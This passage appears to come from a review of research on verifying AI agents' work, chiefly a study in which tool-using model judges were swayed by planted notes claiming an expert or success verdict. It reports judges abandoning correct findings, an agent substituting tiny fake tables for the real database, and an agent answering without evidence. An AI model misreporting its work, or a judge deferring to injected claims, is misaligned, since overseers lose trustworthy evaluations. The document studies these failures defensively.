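*HANSEL* (2026) reports similar benefits from a tool for checking agents that answer questions by browsing the web. The tool extracts evidence from the agent's run for the user to inspect, so they don't have to switch between websites and repeat the agent's steps. Participants verified answers correctly in less time, with less effort and with more confidence. The researchers also saw signs that people might trust the extracted evidence too much. A record of the run can also show when there is no evidence. When asked for the nearest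 wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it was "Answering using domain knowledge" instead of relying on a page it had visited.

Two people reading the same record of an agent's run may disagree about whether the agent checked its work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people labelled 40 randomly chosen records without seeing each other's labels or those of an automatic detector. Their agreement on whether a record contained verification was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when people usually agree if one label is rare. That may have been the case here, since 75 of 81 human labels in another set of records from the same project were "no verification."

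### AI judges that are told a verdict

Developers increasingly use models to judge whether agents succeeded, and some of these judges have tools to run code, query a database or open files in the agent's workspace. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone else's verdict can still sway a judge that has such tools. The study used four judges and about 980 finished tasks with known outcomes, including database changes, web research and software repairs.

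Each judge assessed every task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessments with one sentence added to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. The percentages in the second and third columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Judge | Right verdicts it reversed | Wrong verdicts it corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
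|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Giving some weight to an expert's opinion can be reasonable, and the judges couldn't know that the researchers had picked each note to contradict them. They also changed their verdicts more often when they had been wrong than when they had been right, so sticking to a verdict despite the note was some evidence that it was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet. But these judges could settle the question themselves, and many of the reversals happened after they had done so.

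A panel of three models, including Opus, compared the judges' runs with and without the note. It classed 75 percent of Opus's harmful reversals and 67 percent of Sonnet's as cases where the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then dropped it. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database, then marked the run as a failure because the expert had called it one. The open models more often cut their investigation short or invented a reason for reversing their verdicts.

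Notes claiming success are the closest match to an agent's own report. These notes led the judges to approve 12 to 28 percent of the failed runs they had previously rejected. In one such run, the agent had to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees but built its own tables with 12 rows instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25 percent complete. With a note that the work met every requirement, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables, and rated the work 95 percent complete.

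The wording of the note mattered too. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which kinds of error on a list were present in a failed run. When a note stated as fact that all of them were present, Sonnet marked 46 to 65 percent of those it had previously left unmarked. When the note only asked Sonnet to verify them, it marked 22 to 24 percent. Confident wording had about three times the effect of hedged wording. Even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the run reversed about a tenth of correct verdicts, on average across the judges and sets of tasks.

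None of these notes was an agent's own claim to have checked its work. The closest test placed the note in the record of the run, as if it were one of the agent's messages, which roughly halved its effect. An agent's "all tests pass" may therefore sway a judge less than an expert's verdict would, but probably still enough to matter.

Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet, the judge, that any earlier verdict might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With this warning, Sonnet reversed 5 percent of right verdicts, down from 18 percent, but it also corrected only 12 percent of wrong ones, down from 30 percent. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so a general warning might have less effect. Keeping the agent's report from the judge would prevent the judge from deferring to it, but the judge would also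 miss any true information in the report, such as an admission that part of the work is unfinished.
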